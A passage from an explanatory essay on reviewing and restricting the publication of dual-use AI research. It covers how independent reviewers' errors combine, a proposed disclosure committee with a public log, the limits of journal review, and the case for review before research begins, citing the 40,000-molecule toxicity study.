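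The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same guidance and reason the same way, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrong publication will be closer to 10%. Giving everyone a veto reverses the curse, so that too little is published instead of too much. If five reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful warning, and any one of them can block it, the chance that they suppress it is also 41%.

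A majority vote reduces both errors. If five people judge independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. In practice, rival groups may not know about one another, and people on the same committee influence each other's views. But even a rough version, such as asking several outsiders for opinions before they discuss the case, should work better than leaving the decision to whichever team is most confident.

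*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee that would record, for each restriction on publishing AI research, who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether partial release could reduce it, what level of disclosure the members chose, and when they would reconsider. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Company laboratories could use their own safety teams for much of this work, but would need a named outside reviewer for more important claims. The log would make secrecy easier to challenge, because outsiders could see that something is missing and whom to ask about it.

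Journals can do some of this work, as they did for Urbina's commentary, but a journal usually receives a paper only after it is finished, and many AI papers appear online as preprints first. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports on a September 2025 meeting about these problems that included journal editors and a preprint publisher. Government rules are unsettled too. In May 2025, the United States rescinded its policy on dangerous biological research and ordered officials to replace it.

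Review can also begin before the research does. The National Academies' workshop participants favoured this because nobody can control data or models after release, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for reviewing AI models in biology early. Early reviewers know less about what a project will find, so they will sometimes stop harmless work or approve something dangerous. But they can still change the experiment, for example by having the team test a harmless substitute. Journal reviewers read about the 40,000 molecules after the work was done, so they could only decide how much to cut. Ekins, whose commentary brought invitations from governments and scientific bodies, later asked whether the work should have happened at all.
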